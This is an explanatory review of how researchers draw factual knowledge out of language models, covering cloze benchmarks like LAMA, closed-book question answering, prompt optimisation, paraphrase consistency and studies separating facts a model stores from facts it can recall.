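# Drawing knowledge out of large language models, and when to trust it

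## What does it mean to say that a language model knows something?

A large language model is a computer program that continues text, using statistical patterns learned from a very large body of writing. Much of that writing states facts, so a model that continues it well will often state facts too. For example, it continues "The capital of France is" with "Paris". Information that a model holds in this way is called parametric knowledge, as opposed to information in a document supplied with a question. Elicitation is any method of getting a model to express its parametric knowledge. The methods range from rewording a question, through prefix-tuning (training a few extra vectors that go in front of the input), to retraining the whole model. Judging how well they work requires first deciding what counts as knowing, and researchers have used the word in several incompatible ways.

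### How a model produces an answer

Models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For any run of tokens, a model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary as the next one. The probability of a whole text is the product of these steps:

p(w₁, w₂, …, w_N) = p(w₁) × p(w₂ | w₁) × … × p(w_N | w₁, …, w_N₋₁)

where the bar means "given". Each token passes through a stack of layers, and every layer turns it into a long list of numbers, the model's hidden or internal state at that point. A last step converts the final state into the probabilities. The weights, also known as parameters, are the stored numbers that govern all these calculations. No single weight holds a fact. As Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026), in *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, describe it, a fact emerges from patterns of activity spread across the network.

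Pretraining sets the weights. The training procedure runs through text, compares the model's probabilities with the token that comes next, and adjusts the weights to make that token more likely. Some older models learned instead to fill in words hidden in the middle of a sentence. Neither method marks which sentences state facts, and Cao, Lin and colleagues (2023) concluded from their survey, *The Life Cycle of Knowledge in Big Language Models*, that how and why models acquire or forget facts still needed explaining. BERT, a Google model from 2018 that features in the early experiments, learned from 3.3 billion words, while *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026) lists newer open-weight models that learned from 15 trillion and 36 trillion tokens. After pretraining, developers usually train a model further, either on examples of good answers (fine-tuning) or by rewarding outputs that score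 well (reinforcement learning).

The prompt is the text that a user or program gives the finished model. To answer it, the software picks a token according to the computed probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. It can always take the most likely token, or it can sample, which means drawing tokens at random in proportion to their probabilities. With sampling, the same question can get different answers on different tries, so one answer is weak evidence about the model. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, for example, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) draw eight answers to each question and give the model credit only if more than half of the answers they can grade are right.

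Many current models also have a reasoning mode, often labelled "thinking", in which the model writes intermediate text before its answer. The same model can work with or without this mode. In the Apertus family of open models, the user switches thinking on with each request, according to *Apertus 1.5* (2026). The Qwen3 models work similarly. *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (2026) explains that when thinking is off, the software inserts an empty reasoning section, and the model has been trained to answer directly after it. A result "with reasoning" can involve anything from a sentence to several pages of intermediate text. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) compared five model families at light reasoning settings and found averages from 33 tokens per answer for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 2,639 for Qwen3.5-397B.

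### Could a model replace a knowledge base?

The question of what language models know arose from the practical problem of building knowledge bases. A knowledge base stores facts as triples of subject, relation and object, such as (Dante, born-in, Florence). Building one from text takes a chain of specialised programs whose errors accumulate. Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2019), in *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?*, asked whether one could query a language model directly instead. Their test, LAMA (Language Model Analysis), turns each fact into a sentence with a blank, such as "Dante was born in ___". They define a model as knowing a fact if it fills in the blank correctly.

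They wrote one template by hand for each relation, allowed only answers of a single token, and had each model rank about 21,000 candidate words. They used the models frozen, with their original weights unchanged. BERT-large, with 340 million weights, did best. Its first choice was right this often:

| Source of the facts | Number of facts | BERT-large | Comparison system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google-RE (places and dates of birth, places of death) | 5,527 | 10.5% | 7.6% (relation extractor) |
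| T-REx (41 relations from Wikidata) | 34,039 | 32.3% | 33.8% (relation extractor) |
| ConceptNet (common sense) | 11,458 | 19.2% | 4.8% (most frequent answer) |
| SQuAD (questions rewritten as blanks) | 305 | 17.4% | 37.5% (system that searches documents) |

The relation extractor was given sentences already known to state the facts, and the researchers matched up the names for it. BERT matched its score without this help, which was a surprise at the time. However, a program that always gave the most frequent answer for each relation would have scored 22.0% on T-REx without knowing anything about the subject, which makes BERT's 32.3% somewhat less impressive. BERT scored 74.5% on relations where each subject has one object and each object one subject, as with capitals, but only 24.3% where many subjects go with many objects.

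One published example shows why such scores are hard to interpret. For "Francesco Bartolomeo Conti was born in ___", BERT gave Rome and Florence almost the same probability, with Rome first. The answer is Florence, so the model got no credit, though it came very close. However, its top five guesses were all Italian cities, which the name alone would suggest. Petroni and colleagues argued that a single template gives only a lower bound on what a model knows, since another wording might do better. They also conceded that BERT might have learned which words tend to occur together without "understanding" the sentences. Later work supported this concern. The review *Relational World Knowledge Representation in Contextual Language Models* (2021) reports that BERT's accuracy dropped steeply when researchers added a negation or an irrelevant statement to the prompt, and that it could guess some answers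 from surface cues.

Roberts, Raffel and Shazeer (2020), in *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters*, asked a model real questions instead of having it fill in blanks. The model had to answer factual questions from its weights alone, with no documents and no search. They compared this to a closed-book exam, and the task is still called closed-book question answering. They fine-tuned Google's T5, in sizes from 220 million to 11 billion weights, on questions and answers without the accompanying documents, then tested it on other questions from the same collections. As size increased, scores rose from 25.9% to 32.6% on Natural Questions, a set of real web searches, and from 29.1% to 50.1% on the official test set of TriviaQA, a set of quiz questions. With extra pretraining on sentences that had the names and dates blanked out, the best version reached 35.2% and 61.6%. The best system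 with access to documents at the time scored 41.5% on Natural Questions, but on a third collection, WebQuestions, the closed-book model scored slightly higher, with 42.8% against 42.4%.

These scores understated what T5 could do, because the grading accepted only answers that matched the expected wording almost exactly. When Roberts and colleagues read through 150 answers marked wrong, they found that only 62% were real errors. Twenty were correct but worded differently, another 20 were correct but missing from the answer key, and 17 were for questions that nobody could answer without knowing the date or the article they came from. Allowing for this raised the Natural Questions score from the mid-thirties to 57.8%. Roberts and colleagues also noticed that T5 "hallucinates realistic-looking answers" when it is unsure. A hallucination is a plausible statement by a model that is false or has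 no support. A follow-up, *Can Generative Pre-trained Language Models Serve as Knowledge Bases for Closed-book QA?* (2021), found that BART, a comparable model, had trouble remembering details and also had trouble answering questions about the details it did remember.

Neither experiment is still useful as a measure of capability, but the original idea has returned on a much larger scale. Researchers can now have a model write its own list of facts instead of testing it on an existing one. A program asks the model for triples about one subject, then about each new name in the answers, and so on. Ghosh, Giordano and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing a KB Elicitation of Frontier LLM Knowledge*, examined 100 million statements that GPT-4.1 had produced in this way, at a cost of over $14,000. They estimated that about 75% were accurate and found inconsistency to be a major problem. Hu, Nguyen and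 Razniewski (2026), in *GPTKB 2.0*, built a smaller collection of 38.4 million statements, and of 200 that people checked, 94.5% were true. The two collections were built and checked differently, so the difference in accuracy does not measure progress in the models. For instance, GPTKB 2.0 includes a description of each subject in the request, which distinguishes Munich the city from *Munich* the film.

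### Three things that "knows" can mean

When someone writes that a model knows a fact, they may mean that it has produced the fact at least once, that it produces the fact however the question is worded, or that its internal states favour the fact over false alternatives. A question about a Swedish bus shows how much these senses can differ. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) asked Google's Gemma 2 9B "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" and sampled 1,000 answers. The B58 is a bus from Volvo Buses, but BMW makes an engine called B58. The researchers also trained a probe, a simple classifier that uses the model's internal state to estimate whether a candidate answer to a question is right. They trained it on other questions, so it could not have learned this fact in training.

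| Candidate answer | Correct? | Probability that the model generates it | Probability of "True" when asked to check it | Probe's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BMW | no | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Volvo | yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | no | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | no | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| Stellantis | no | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| Volvo Buses | yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |

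If knowing a fact only requires producing it once, Gemma knows this one, since "Volvo" comes up about once in 80 tries. (The fuller answer, "Volvo Buses", never came up.) If it requires producing the fact however the question is worded, Gemma does not know it, because even this one plain wording yields "BMW" three times out of four. If it depends on the model's internal states, Gemma does know it, because the probe ranks both correct answers above every wrong one.

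Under the lenient standard, a model given enough tries will get some answers right by luck, and here it may have echoed a word from the question. Calderon and colleagues use a more careful version, in which a fact is encoded if the model can reproduce it in at least one favourable context, such as the article where it first appeared. Recall means producing an encoded fact in response to an ordinary question. The internal standard identifies hidden knowledge, which is facts that a model's internal states reveal but its answers do not. This matters to researchers but doesn't help someone who asks about the bus and still gets "BMW". The probe's evidence is also comparative, because it ranks the right answer, "Volvo Buses", first but gives it a score under one half, which is too low to show confidence that the answer is right.

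Knowing a fact seems to require consistency, but it is hard to say how much. Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024), in *Defining Knowledge*, point out that a model may complete "The capital of Germany is" with Berlin and a rephrased version with Hamburg, which surely counts against its knowing the capital. It is less clear whether a model must also get a fact's consequences right. When they asked Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, about platypuses, it answered that platypuses are mammals, that platypuses lay eggs, and that mammals do not lay eggs. On the strictest of the five philosophical definitions they tried, the model therefore does not know that platypuses are mammals, though plenty of people would fail the same test. The model passes on a more practical definition, which requires only that a belief lead to mostly correct predictions. Experts also disagree about whether language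 models know things. In a survey of 105 people by Fierro and colleagues, 54% of the philosophers said that language models do not know things at present and 11% said that they do, while 31% of the computer scientists said that they do not and 34% said that they do.

Talk of belief can also be judged by whether it helps predict what a model will do. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) gave models 500 cases in each of three areas, one of them whether a patient should have a test for kidney disease. They asked about every case in 16 ways, including as a probability, a yes-or-no decision and a bet. From some of the answers they inferred a single number per case, the model's degree of belief, and used it to predict the rest. This worked well for the most capable models, where the predictions ranked the actual answers correctly about 80% to 95% of the time. Weaker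 models were much less coherent. These results make the consistency standard look less hopeless than the platypus example does, but the cases tested judgement under uncertainty more than recall of stored facts, and a model can be perfectly consistent and still be wrong.

### True, false and impossible to check

Whatever the standard, someone has to decide whether the statement is true, and they need a third option for when the evidence doesn't settle it. In *FEVER*, Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues (2018) had people compare 185,445 claims with Wikipedia and label each one as supported, refuted or lacking enough information. One example is the claim "Shakira is Canadian". Wikipedia describes her as a Colombian singer, but people can hold two citizenships, so the annotators' instructions favoured the third label unless they found something more explicit. A claim that nobody can check against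 the available evidence may still be true, so counting all such claims as false would understate what a model knows, while counting them all as true would overstate it.

Statements generated by a language model are often hard to verify. More than a third of the entities in GPTKB 2.0 have no entry in Wikidata, the largest public knowledge base, so Hu and colleagues had to check samples against the web, and added the grades "plausible" and "implausible" between "true" and "false". The ratings also depended on context. An automatic judge rated 92.8% of the statements as true when it could read a description of the subject, compared with 80.0% when it could not.

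Truth about the world is also different from faithfulness to a text in the model's prompt. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with the Summer Olympics. A model whose training text ends in September 2023 may answer that the latest Games took place in Tokyo in 2021. That answer agrees with its training text, but it was false by the end of 2024 because Paris had since hosted the Games. If the prompt contains a document placing the 2024 Games on Mars, and the user asks where they took place according to the document, the answer "Paris" would be true but unfaithful to the document.

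People use the word "hallucination" for both kinds of failure. According to *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026), the term came into use for tasks such as summarising, where there was one source text to be faithful to, and its meaning blurred once models began answering from their weights. Bang and colleagues would restrict it to statements that conflict with the training data or the prompt, which would exclude the outdated Tokyo answer. That distinction matters less to a user who needs the right city than to developers, because the two failures have different remedies. An outdated answer calls for newer information, for example through retrieval, which means fetching outside documents and giving them to the model with the question. A model that invents an answer to fill a gap needs to learn abstention, which means declining to answer.

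An outside observer often can't tell which failure has occurred. Brink and colleagues cite an Air Canada chatbot that told a customer that a bereavement fare could be claimed within 90 days. No such rule existed, and the airline was liable for the misinformation. The chatbot might have misread a policy in its prompt or supplied a rule from its weights, and the customer would have seen the same sentence either way.

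## How much does the wording of a prompt change what a model reveals?

Petroni and colleagues regarded their scores with hand-written templates as a lower bound on what BERT knows. In *How Can We Know What Language Models Know?*, Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2019) explained why BERT might know more than those scores showed. A model that learned where Barack Obama was born from a sentence like "The birth place of Barack Obama is Honolulu, Hawaii" may fail to complete "Barack Obama was born in ___". In one of their examples, BERT completed "DirectX is developed by ___" with Intel and ranked the right answer, Microsoft, second. When "created" replaced "developed", Microsoft came first by a narrow margin. Within two years, researchers had raised the lower bound considerably. However, a right answer counts as knowledge only if the model is not guessing, and this condition turned out to be very important.

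### The search for better prompts

Jiang and colleagues generated candidate prompts by mining and paraphrasing. To mine prompts, they found Wikipedia sentences that mention both the subject and the object of a known fact, and turned the words between them into a template, so "Barack Obama was born in Hawaii" gives "x was born in y". When the important words come before both names, as in "The capital of France is Paris", they used a grammatical parser to find the linking phrase. To paraphrase a prompt, they translated it into German and back to get up to 49 variants, then kept the most probable ones.

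They ranked the candidates on a separate set of training facts, and either used the best prompt for each relation or combined several. The combination scores each possible answer y for a subject x with a weighted sum:

score(y) = w₁ log P(y | x, prompt 1) + w₂ log P(y | x, prompt 2) + …

Here P is the probability that the model gives y in the blank, and the weights w, which add up to 1, come from training. Because the sum uses logarithms, a very low probability under one prompt can rule out an answer.

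On the Wikidata part of LAMA, the fill-in-the-blank benchmark, BERT-base (the smaller version of BERT) got 31.1% right with hand-written prompts. The best single prompts raised this to 34.1%, and the weighted combination raised it to 39.6%. Accuracy was 52.6% if a fact counted as correct whenever any candidate prompt produced it, though that includes lucky guesses. Some tiny edits had large effects. Changing "plays in ___ position" to "plays at ___ position" raised accuracy on athletes' positions by 23.2 percentage points.

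A prompt doesn't have to be good English. Shin, Razeghi and colleagues (2020), in *AutoPrompt*, had a program choose the words. Each prompt consists of the subject, five or seven "trigger" tokens and the blank, and the triggers start out as empty placeholders. The program then improves them one at a time:

1. It computes a gradient, which shows how small changes to the trigger's input vector would change the probability of the right answers to a batch of training facts.
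2. It uses the gradient to estimate the benefit of swapping in each token in the vocabulary. For a token with input vector w, the estimate is w · ∇ log P(right answer).
3. It tries out the most promising tokens, keeps the one that works best, and repeats the process.

After a program searched for prompts using up to 1,000 facts per relation, BERT-base got 43.3% of its answers right. Most of the prompts were gibberish. For example, the prompt for what kind of music Hall Overton played was "Hall Overton fireplacemade antique son alto ___".

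Zhong, Friedman and Chen (2021), in *Factual Probing Is [MASK]*, went a step further and gave up real tokens altogether. A model begins by converting each token into a vector, which in BERT-base is a list of 768 numbers. Their method, OptiPrompt, adjusts these numbers directly, so the finished prompt need not correspond to any words. BERT itself stays frozen. For each relation, training looks for the prompt vectors that minimise

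L = −(1/n) Σ log P(right object | subject, prompt vectors)

where the sum runs over n training facts, about 800 per relation. OptiPrompt reached 48.6% when the vectors started from the words of the hand-written prompts. (Prefix-tuning, a related method, places trained vectors in every layer of the model.) The hand-written prompts still won on capital cities, with 68.0% against 59.6%, perhaps because few prompts work well there and the search has trouble finding them.

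### Reading a fact out or teaching it

Some of the rise from 31.1% to 48.6% may reflect what these methods learned about likely answers, rather than extra facts held by BERT. They all learned from other facts of the same kind, which can reveal a lot about the likely answers. For instance, more than half of the native-language questions have the answer French. Jiang and colleagues also calculated accuracy separately for each distinct answer and averaged the results, so that French counted no more than any other language. By this measure, their best single prompts for BERT-base scored 22.8%, the same as the hand-written ones, and the weighted combination scored 26.6%.

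Zhong and colleagues tested how much of LAMA could be answered without a language model. A simple word-counting classifier fitted to the training facts got 24.6% right. It learned that Chevrolet makes the Chevrolet Impala and that organisations with "football" in their names tend to belong to FIFA. They then trained OptiPrompt on a network with BERT's architecture but random weights, which holds no facts. It still got 19.9% right, compared with 50.8% for the real BERT on the same questions. Nearly all of these correct answers came from giving the most common answer every time, which works well for some relations, such as the questions about continents, where Antarctica is right 72% of the time.

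AutoPrompt scored 0% on the random network, but this doesn't clear it of the same charge. When Zhong and colleagues ran its prompts on the real BERT, the one for the position that a person held produced "bishop" for every single person. To estimate how much of each method's gain came from such patterns, they divided LAMA into easy and hard facts. A fact was easy if the word-counting classifier could predict it, or if a BERT with some or all of its weights randomised could do so after fine-tuning on the training facts. These are their results for BERT-base, including a slightly lower score for AutoPrompt than its creators reported:

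| Facts | Hand-written prompts | Best single prompt from Jiang and colleagues | AutoPrompt | OptiPrompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,546 easy facts | 41.5% | 47.0% | 68.2% | 75.6% |
| 23,493 hard facts | 24.3% | 25.6% | 26.7% | 33.0% |
| All 34,039 facts | 31.1% | 34.1% | 42.2% | 48.6% |

AutoPrompt beats the hand-written prompts by 11.1 points overall but by only 2.4 on the hard facts, so most of its gain probably didn't come from knowledge BERT already held. OptiPrompt beats them by 17.5 points overall and by 8.7 on the hard facts. This is reasonable evidence that better prompts draw out some facts that the hand-written ones miss. However, a fact counts as "hard" if three fairly simple models failed to predict it, and OptiPrompt may have found subtler patterns that those models missed.

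Typical answers can raise the scores of hand-written prompts too. In *Knowledgeable or Educated Guess?*, Cao, Lin and colleagues (2021) built a second test with the same 41 relations, in which every answer to a relation occurs equally often. BERT-large's accuracy fell from 30.4% to 16.5%. Its five most frequent answers to each relation made up 52% of its predictions, although the five most common right answers covered less than 8% of the cases. Its predictions also stayed similar when the researchers hid the subject and left only "___ was born in ___". For finding out where people had worked, the prompt "was born in" was even more accurate than "used to work in", at 40.3% against 11.0%, because the places that "was born in" tends to produce happen to match the common answers.

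Cao and colleagues concluded that the earlier scores measured how well prompts fitted the test rather than how well BERT recalled facts. That seems too strong, because BERT scored 16.5% on their balanced test, where always giving the most common answer would score only about 1.7%. A low score can also result from a mismatch between the prompt's grammar and the answer key. The hand-written template for citizenship, "x is y citizen", scored 0%, but it calls for "Norwegian" where the answer key has "Norway".

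A fair probe has to establish how well the same method would do without the knowledge being tested. This means running the prompt search on a random network, balancing the answers, checking what the prompt produces with the subject hidden, and removing names that give the answer away. On a version of LAMA without such names, the hand-written prompts drop to 21.8% and OptiPrompt to 38.4%.

Even a control that uses a random network can greatly understate how much a trained prompt learns with the help of a real model. Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022) found this by accident in *Probing via Prompting*, when they gave every word a random part of speech and trained a prefix to make GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, reproduce these labels. GPT-2 could not have known the labels beforehand, yet it got 74.5% right, while a GPT-2 with random weights got only 7.7%. The survey *Give Me the Facts!* (2023) adds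 that some prompts may do better because they resemble the pretraining text, and recommends taking that text into account. Such a gain would still be elicitation, since the fact comes from the model.

### The same question in other words

Most people ask questions in their own words, without optimising the prompt, and would like the same answer however they phrase it. Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models*, built a test called ParaRel, with 328 paraphrased templates for 38 relations. It measures how often a model gives the same answer to different paraphrases, whether or not the answer is right. As *The Effect of Scaling, Retrieval Augmentation and Form on the Factual Consistency* (2023) explains, the test uses relations with only one right answer per subject and makes the model choose from a fixed list. Even with these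 constraints, which make consistency easier, every model that Elazar and colleagues tried had poor consistency, though it varied greatly between relations.

Some inconsistency may arise because the paraphrases differ in meaning. *Factual Consistency of Multilingual Pretrained Language Models* (2022), which uses the same approach, gives "[X] was born in [Y]" and "[X] is originally from [Y]" as an example. Many people were born in one city and come from another, so a model that answers the two prompts differently could be right both times.

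Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, took more care over this. They had GPT-4.1-mini write the paraphrases, discarded those too close to the original wording, and used two automatic checks to remove any that changed the meaning. When people reviewed about 1,250 pairs, they agreed with the checks at least 92% of the time. The researchers also turned off random sampling, so that changes in the answers would come from the wording. They tested 13 models, including on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, and TruthfulQA, which targets popular misconceptions:

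| Model | SimpleQA, original wording right | SimpleQA, every wording right | TruthfulQA, original wording right | TruthfulQA, every wording right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 38.3% | 25.0% | 76.3% | 58.5% |
| GPT-4o | 19.8% | 7.6% | 56.6% | 40.2% |
| Qwen3 32B, thinking off | 4.2% | 1.6% | 65.2% | 44.1% |
| Qwen3 32B, thinking on | 3.8% | 0.8% | 81.8% | 69.8% |

An ordinary benchmark score shows almost none of the effect of wording. GPT-4.1 averaged 37.4% on SimpleQA across the different wordings, almost the same as on the original questions. But when Faghih and colleagues replaced its first answer to each question with the majority result across the paraphrases, it lost 11.3% of the questions it had first answered correctly and gained 7.2% of the rest. The gains and losses cancelled out because it had failed on more questions than it had answered correctly.

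Faghih and colleagues report that, on average across two factual and two mathematical tests, larger models are more consistent and reasoning before answering helps. But while reasoning made Qwen3 32B much more consistent on TruthfulQA, it did not on SimpleQA, where the model's original answer differed from the majority result on 20.5% of questions with reasoning and 15.0% without. (The two runs did not cover exactly the same questions.) A plausible reason is that reasoning can help a model reject a popular misconception but can't supply an obscure date.

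Wording also affects whether a model attempts an answer. GPT-4o declined 55.8% of the SimpleQA questions in their original form and an average of 63.6% across the paraphrases. One proposed remedy is to have the model write several paraphrases of a question before answering it, but this can also produce many more wrong answers. When Faghih and colleagues tried it, the share of right answers rose for six of seven models. GPT-3.5's share rose from 9.2% to 12.3%, but its wrong answers rose from 39.5% to 68.2% because it declined far less often. GPT-4.1 did better, with 41.8% right instead of 39.4% and hardly any more errors.

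They also treat one right answer under any wording as strong evidence that the model has the knowledge, since a random guess would almost never be right. This reasoning is stronger when the answer is a person's name than when there are only a few plausible answers, because several attempts then make a lucky guess more likely.

Other recent studies, mostly of multiple-choice questions, found similar results. In *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025), models changed their answers to 15% to 30% of questions when the wording changed. *RoParQ* (2025) found that larger models are usually more consistent, though gaps remain, and that training small models on paraphrases can make them about as consistent as much larger ones. The strongest model in the study by Faghih and colleagues, GPT-4.1, dates from 2025, so the newest models may well be more consistent than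 those tested.

### Several right answers, or none

LAMA gives credit for one answer per question, but many questions have several. Italy borders six countries, so a prompt that gets only "France" out of a model misses the other five. Singhania, Razniewski and Weikum (2023), in *Extracting Multi-valued Relations from Language Models*, examined seven such relations, including the neighbours of countries and the instruments that musicians play. They had BERT-large rank its 500 most probable answers, removed those of the wrong type, and then had to decide where to cut off the list.

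They scored the result by precision (the share of listed answers that are right), recall (the share of right answers that are on the list) and F1 (2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)). The simplest rule, keeping a fixed number of top answers, worked best, with 54.1% precision, 50.8% recall and an average F1 of 49.5%. Choosing the best possible cut-off for each list would have raised the average F1 to 61.3%. No cut-off could have produced a perfect score, because about 28% of the right answers never appeared on the lists.

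Using BERT to decide which of its candidate answers to keep made the results worse. One method had it complete "Italy borders a total of ___ countries", and similar sentences for the other relations. It nearly always gave a number above ten, while the average number of right answers was between one and ten, so the lists came out too long and F1 fell to 35.1%. BERT could often name a country's neighbours but could not give a usable estimate of how many there were. Another method had BERT check each candidate with a yes-or-no question. It answered "yes" for almost everything, and F1 fell to 8.0%.

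The best prompt for one answer is not always the best for a full list, either. "People of [X] mostly speak in ___" was the most reliable way to get one official language of a country, while "___ is the main language of [X]" gave the best list. OptiPrompt, which learns from one right answer at a time, lost its usual advantage on lists. With ideal cut-offs, its lists scored 57.7%, below the 61.3% for hand-written prompts, although Singhania and colleagues had picked the hand-written prompts from 50 candidates per relation.

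Current models usually write out a list instead of filling in a blank, which makes the cut-off harder to study. As Singhania and colleagues point out, each name a model writes changes the probabilities of the names that follow, so the probabilities no longer rank the names cleanly.

Some questions have no correct answers to list. Iceland has no land borders, but a rule that always keeps the top three answers will give it three neighbours. Setting a minimum probability instead can leave the list empty, as long as the model doesn't give a high probability to a false answer. With a chat model, the prompt can allow "none" as an answer. But "none" is a factual claim that can be wrong, so the prompt should also let the model abstain by answering "I don't know". If the prompt offers only one of these options, it is hard to tell which the model would have chosen.

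## When a model gets a fact wrong, is the fact missing or only out of reach?

A wrong answer doesn't show whether a model lacks the fact or has it but failed to produce it. For instance, a model may say correctly that Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk club in Manchester, yet fail to name the band when asked who played their first gig there. If a fact is missing, developers need a larger model, more training text or retrieval. If it is in the weights but out of reach, a better prompt, some reasoning or different training after pretraining might be enough.

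*Measuring the Knowledge Acquisition-Utilization Gap in Pre-trained Language Models* (Kazemnejad, Rezagholizadeh and colleagues, 2023) was an early attempt to separate facts a model lacks from facts it has but can't use. The researchers used trained prompts to find out which LAMA facts a model could complete. They then fine-tuned the model to pick out the sentence that stated a fact from a set of false or irrelevant ones, training it on 60% of the facts it had completed correctly and testing it on the other 40%. BERT completed 47% of all the facts but picked the right sentence for only 78% of the test facts, so they counted 37% of all the facts as usable. Larger models, with up to 13 billion weights, completed more facts, but the gap between completing a fact and using it remained. However, trained prompts also help a model guess typical answers, so BERT may never have stored some of the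 facts it seemed unable to use.

### Ten questions about each fact

Calderon and colleagues built a test for current models called WikiProfile, which has 2,150 facts from the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia articles. One of them is that the bassist Bobby Paterson formed the Scottish band Love and Money with three former members of Friends Again. There are ten questions about each fact:

- Two encoding tests include text from the article. In one, the model sees the article up to the words "along with bassist" and has to continue it. In the other, it sees the article text followed by a question asking for the bassist's name.
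- Four ordinary questions come without the article. Two are forward questions, which ask for the bassist, and two are reversed questions, which ask for the band. Each pair has one question that keeps close to the article's wording and one in a conversational style.
- Four multiple-choice questions repeat the ordinary ones with four options each.

A model passes a question if more than half of its gradable answers, out of eight tries, are right. A fact is encoded if the model passes at least one of the two encoding tests, and the model knows the fact if it passes all four ordinary questions. The encoding tests always ran without reasoning, to make it harder for a model to work out an answer that it had not stored. The ordinary questions ran both with and without reasoning. In total, 13 models produced more than four million answers. These are the results for six of them:

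| Model | Neither encoded nor known | Encoded but not known, even with reasoning | Encoded, known only with reasoning | Encoded, known without reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.6% | 10.9% | 14.9% | 72.2% |
| GPT-5 | 4.0% | 12.2% | 21.5% | 61.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 6.8% | 17.6% | 17.9% | 56.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.1% | 19.6% | 10.3% | 65.7% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 23.1% | 31.6% | 8.6% | 36.2% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 85.2% | 13.0% | 0.5% | 0.9% |

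(The remaining 1% or less are facts that a model could not reproduce with the article but got right with reasoning.)

Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 encode 95% to 98% of the facts. But the encoded facts that they fail to recall without reasoning make up 26% of all the facts for Gemini 3 Pro and 34% for GPT-5. In models trained to reason, reasoning recovers 40% to 65% of such facts, but only 5% to 20% of the facts that they don't encode. These recovery figures slightly overstate the benefit of reasoning, because a fact that a model recalls without reasoning still counts as recalled if reasoning leads it to a wrong answer. Even so, they suggest that reasoning mostly helps models recall facts that they already encode.

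Calderon and colleagues conclude that the main obstacle for the strongest models is now recall rather than storage. Their conclusion depends on whether it is fair to compare the encoding tests with the ordinary questions.

### How much of the gap comes from the definitions?

A model counts as encoding a fact if it passes either of two tests, but as knowing it only if it passes all four questions. This difference in scoring can produce a large gap by itself. Suppose a model had a 90% chance of passing any question, with or without the article, and each result was independent. It would pass at least one of the two encoding tests 99% of the time (1 − 0.1²), but all four ordinary questions only 66% of the time (0.9⁴). Much like GPT-5, it would appear to encode nearly every fact but be unable to recall a third of them, even though seeing the article made no difference. Real answers about the same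 fact are not independent, so the true effect is smaller, but it probably accounts for some of the gap.

Calderon and colleagues checked whether their results depended on the pass mark of 0.5. When they raised it as high as 0.99, the strongest models still encoded nearly all the facts, and recall failures became a larger problem. The exact pass mark therefore matters little, but changing it doesn't remove the mismatch between "one of two" and "all four". They also ran 104 statistical tests comparing the two styles of wording and found no significant differences. But these tests compared overall success rates, which can stay the same while many individual answers change, as happened with GPT-4.1 on SimpleQA.

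The forward questions offer a fairer comparison because they ask for the same answer as the encoding tests. Without reasoning, GPT-5 passed both forward questions for 82.9% of the facts it encodes and failed at least one for about 17%. The failure rate rose to about 35% when it also had to pass the reversed questions, so about half of its recall gap comes from facts it can recall forward but not in reverse. The 17% is a better estimate of how often GPT-5 can produce an answer with the article but not without it, although recall still requires passing both questions while encoding requires passing only one of the tests.

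Even this difference shows a failure of recall only if the article doesn't give the answer away. To prevent this, Calderon and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro reject passages that contained the answer or made it easy to guess. One unsuitable passage in their instructions gives the Persian name of the Strait of Hormuz and then says that the strait lies between "___", so the name points to Iran. Their example of a suitable passage says that Michael Jackson's "Thriller" includes a spoken part by the horror actor "___", because filling in Vincent Price takes specific knowledge. Only 36% of the candidate passages passed this and two other checks.

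Gemma 3 1B encodes only 14% of the facts, so most of the passages can't make the answer obvious. But a large model knows more and could make inferences that a small one can't. The instructions also allow a passage about a stadium in Athens that hosted the first modern Olympics, where the location suggests part of the answer. A stronger control would use articles about events after a model's training text ends. The model could answer questions about those only by inference, and researchers could subtract its success rate from the results.

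The facts that a model gets right only after reasoning are better evidence of a recall problem, because they don't depend on the article. The model could not simply have deduced most of them, since each question asks about a single link, such as who played bass in a band. If it can name the bassist after some reasoning, the name was probably already in its weights.

### Rare facts

Researchers have long known that models do worse on rare facts, and they have usually attributed this to limited capacity, meaning that a small model runs out of room before it learns them. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2022), Kandpal and colleagues found that accuracy on rare facts rises linearly with the logarithm of a model's size. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) reports that the fit was almost perfect within the BLOOM family of models.

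Calderon and colleagues instead conclude that the strongest models encode most rare facts but have trouble recalling them. They compared facts from the most visited fifth of the Wikipedia pages they used with facts from the least visited fifth. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 99.5% of the popular facts and 94.5% of the rare ones. Without reasoning, it could recall 84.6% of the popular facts it encoded, but only 63.3% of the rare ones. In small models such as Gemma 3 4B, rare facts are much more often missing altogether.

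This comparison has the same weakness as the overall gap. In the calculation above, lowering the chance of passing each question from 96% to 89% would reduce the share of encoded facts only from 99.8% to 98.8%, but it would reduce the share of facts that the model knows from 85% to 63%. So if rare facts were just a bit harder on every question, we would still expect a small difference in encoding and a large difference in recall.

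Reasoning again provides more convincing evidence. It raised Gemini 3 Pro's recall of encoded rare facts by 20.1 points, a gain equal to more than half of those the model had missed. Many of the missed facts were therefore within reach. Reasoning raised recall of popular facts by 11.3 points, but the model had missed fewer of those to begin with.

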